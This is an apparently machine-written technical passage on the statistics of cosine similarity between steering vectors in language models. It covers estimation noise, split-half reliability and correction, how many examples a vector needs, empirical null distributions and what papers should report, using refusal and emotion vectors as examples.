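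Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they built vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging. The cosines between the optimized vectors and the difference-in-means vectors were at most 0.04 in absolute value. On MMLU in the largest model, all four methods raised the rate of admitting the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. The cosines come from GPQA, where the effects were smaller, so the comparison between the cosines and the MMLU increases is not exact.

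In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for size have a cosine of −0.02 at the middle layers, yet the text vector steers images 1.44 times as effectively as the image vector. The image vectors in that model are weak, which inflates the ratio, but the text vector still steers images without pointing in the same direction as the image vector.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that, for small interventions, the effect on the output is approximately a matrix multiplied by the steering vector. If that matrix maps some directions to zero, adding any amount of those directions to a steering vector changes its cosine with other vectors but not its effect.

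For five traits in two models, the cosines between the difference-in-means vector and the first principal component of the same activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. In eight of the ten cases, the two vectors' effects differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a common cutoff for a negligible difference, and the largest difference was 0.25. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 should be treated with caution, since two vectors that point in partly opposite directions could have the same effect only because neither has much effect at the strength used.

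Orthogonal directions can also influence each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examines two directions that control whether a model refuses requests, one constructed to be exactly orthogonal to the other. Removing either direction from the activations weakened the other in later layers.

### How noise lowers a cosine

Estimation noise can also make related vectors look nearly orthogonal. Every difference vector contains sampling error, which makes the vector longer. If the errors in two vectors are independent, they add nothing to the dot product on average, so the cosine moves towards zero.

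Split-half reliability measures how much this matters:

1. Divide the examples at random into two halves.
2. Build the vector separately from each half, and take the cosine *r* between the two.
3. Repeat with many random splits and average.
4. Convert the result to the full sample size with the Spearman–Brown formula, *R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

The last step is necessary because each half has twice the squared error of the full sample. If the real difference has squared length δ² and the full sample's error has squared length *E*, then *r* is about δ²/(δ² + 2*E*). The formula turns this into δ²/(δ² + *E*), the cosine to expect between two vectors built from separate full-sized samples.

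For two vectors with reliabilities *R*ₐ and *R*_b,

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_a R_b}$$

so dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the two reliabilities estimates the cosine without noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it on correlations between language models' errors, where reliabilities of at least 0.75 mean that a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as 0.22 or more.

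Two equal cosines can lead to different conclusions after correction. In Kuli's split-half comparison of emotion vectors, angry had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. If surprise agrees with itself about as well as angry does, the corrected cosine is above 0.9, so the two directions are almost indistinguishable at this sample size. UniAR's text and image vectors for colour also have a cosine of 0.60, but their split-half cosines are at least 0.91. Correction raises their cosine to at most 0.63, so the two directions really are different.

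Noise doesn't explain the small cosines in Emu3.5 either. The least stable image vectors for emotion and left–right position had a split-half cosine of 0.45, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.62. Correcting for noise with that reliability raises the emotion cosine only from 0.09 to about 0.12.

Correcting a cosine for noise doesn't make it more significant. Noise lowers the observed cosine and also narrows an empirical null built from vectors with the same noise, so a researcher who corrects the cosine has to correct the null too. The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. An observed cosine of 0.3 with reliabilities of 0.05 and 0.1 would become 4.2, which is impossible. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements taken from trained models, proposes a procedure that includes the option of not applying the correction.

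### How many examples a vector needs

Braun measured how quickly steering vectors stabilize in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 36 datasets, he built a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 at each size. For most datasets, cosine similarity with the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 by default.

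These cosines overstate reliability because the reference vector includes the subset's own pairs. If a dataset only just reaches a cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs, two vectors built from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76. At 150 pairs, a cosine of 0.95 with the reference corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from separate sets. That may be stable enough for steering, but two vectors with a true cosine of 1 would have a measured cosine of only about 0.86.

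The number of examples needed depends on how far apart the two groups are. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected split-half cosine as

$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

where *n* is the number of examples per group and ρ is the distance between the group means, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. Simulations agreed with the formula to within 0.0015. With 512 examples per group, *d* = 4,096 and ρ = 3, the expected cosine is 0.22. Two estimates of exactly the same direction would then look barely related.

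Varshney measured much more favourable values in Qwen2.5 1.5B. With 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, ρ was between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, which gives split-half cosines of 0.978 to 0.994. Two separate samples of 256 per group would give slightly higher cosines, from 0.989 to 0.997. Harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart, though, so subtler concepts will probably need more examples.

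To a good approximation, noise affects the average split-half cosine only through its total variance. Whether the noise is concentrated in a few directions hardly matters, although it does affect the spread of chance cosines.

### Above chance, identical, or relevant to behaviour

A cosine can be far above chance and still far below what two estimates of the same direction would give. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared cosines with both baselines. They used Polish, English and French word vectors aligned to a common space. From people's ratings of words, they estimated a direction in each language for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and, except in French, dominance. They then took the cosine between the directions for each pair of languages.

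To test whether two directions are more alike than expected by chance, they shuffled which rating belongs to which word 1,000 times, which gives a null centred on zero. To test whether the directions differ, they pooled the words from both languages, shuffled the language labels and refitted one direction per group. Both shuffled groups come from the same mixture of words, so this null is close to 1, and a real difference between the languages puts the observed cosine below it.

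Every comparison was above chance (*p* < 0.001). The 95% intervals for the cosines between English and Polish directions ran from 0.87 to 0.89 for valence, but only from 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance. The dominance directions are therefore clearly related but probably not the same.

The researchers caution that the test for a difference is only approximately valid because the lexicons contain different words. The French lexicon is also much smaller than the others, with 993 usable words compared with 13,541 in English, so noise probably lowers the French cosines.

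The same two tests work for steering vectors. To test whether honesty and politeness have different directions, a researcher can pool the contrastive pairs for both concepts, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute a vector from each group, leaving the positive and negative labels unchanged. If the cosine between the original vectors is lower than nearly all of the cosines from the shuffled groups, the directions differ. With enough data, this test will detect even trivial differences, so the size of the cosine matters more than the p-value.

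Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that two directions are identical. Varshney compared the refusal direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.965, below the split-half cosine of 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005) within the 4-bit model, so the direction had moved more than noise would explain. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999. Varshney recommends reporting this as "no detected movement" unless the researchers have run an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable difference fixed in advance.

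Neither test shows whether an overlap matters for behaviour. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors from different question sets, but the vectors had almost no steering effect on most of those sets. In Gemma 3 12B, the BBH vector steered the model on MMLU despite a cosine of 0.04 with the MMLU vector. Testing whether an overlap matters requires an intervention, such as removing the shared component from one vector and measuring how much of its effect remains. The experiment also needs control vectors, because even perpendicular vectors had some effect in the *SteerCheck* audit.

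### Where 1/sqrt(d) is enough

Computing the theoretical baseline requires no activations, comparison concepts or random seed, so two researchers with the same model will get the same number. An empirical null depends on which concepts, prompts and layers its author chose, and a careless choice can make almost any cosine look consistent with chance.

The choice of null rarely matters for a cosine of 0.9 between vectors built from separate data, provided no shared offset or reference group explains the similarity. The 1/sqrt(d) baseline is correct when one of the vectors is random, as with random control vectors or untrained networks.

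The 1/sqrt(*d*) baseline is useful as a first screen. If the true null is centred on zero and at least as wide as the theoretical one, a cosine that doesn't exceed 2/sqrt(*d*) won't exceed the true null's cutoff either, so researchers don't need to build an empirical null for it. They do need a null from the model's own activations for cosines between 2/sqrt(*d*) and about 0.6, and for claims about which concepts are unusually similar.

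### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a cosine between two difference vectors if the paper gives:

- the width, layer and token position, and the number of examples in each group, including any examples or reference group that the two vectors share;
- the centre and spread of an empirical null, how the researchers built it, and where the observed cosine ranks within it;
- the split-half reliability of each vector, with the uncorrected cosine next to any corrected one;
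- the number of layers and pairs searched before choosing the one reported;
- which claim the cosine supports: overlap above chance, a shared direction, or a shared effect on behaviour.

Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of cosines between the control vectors and the real one, which takes one line of linear algebra once the activations are stored. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) already follows the advice about reliability. It measures the cosine between the direction for a change in the cost of missed cases and the direction for a change in the cost of false alarms, then compares it with each direction's split-half cosine instead of 1.

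A summary across several layers should average the cosines computed at each layer, because averaging the vectors first mixes nearly perpendicular directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the two methods gave results that differed by a factor of about eight.

In an invented example, a paper reports a cosine of 0.31 between its honesty and politeness vectors, each built from 250 pairs at layer 16, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.90. It also reports that 40 other concepts built from the same templates gave 780 cosines with a median of 0.08. Corrected for reliability, the cosine between honesty and politeness is 0.34, so they are clearly different directions. They are also more alike than most pairs of concepts, though 4% of the 780 pairs have a cosine of 0.31 or higher.
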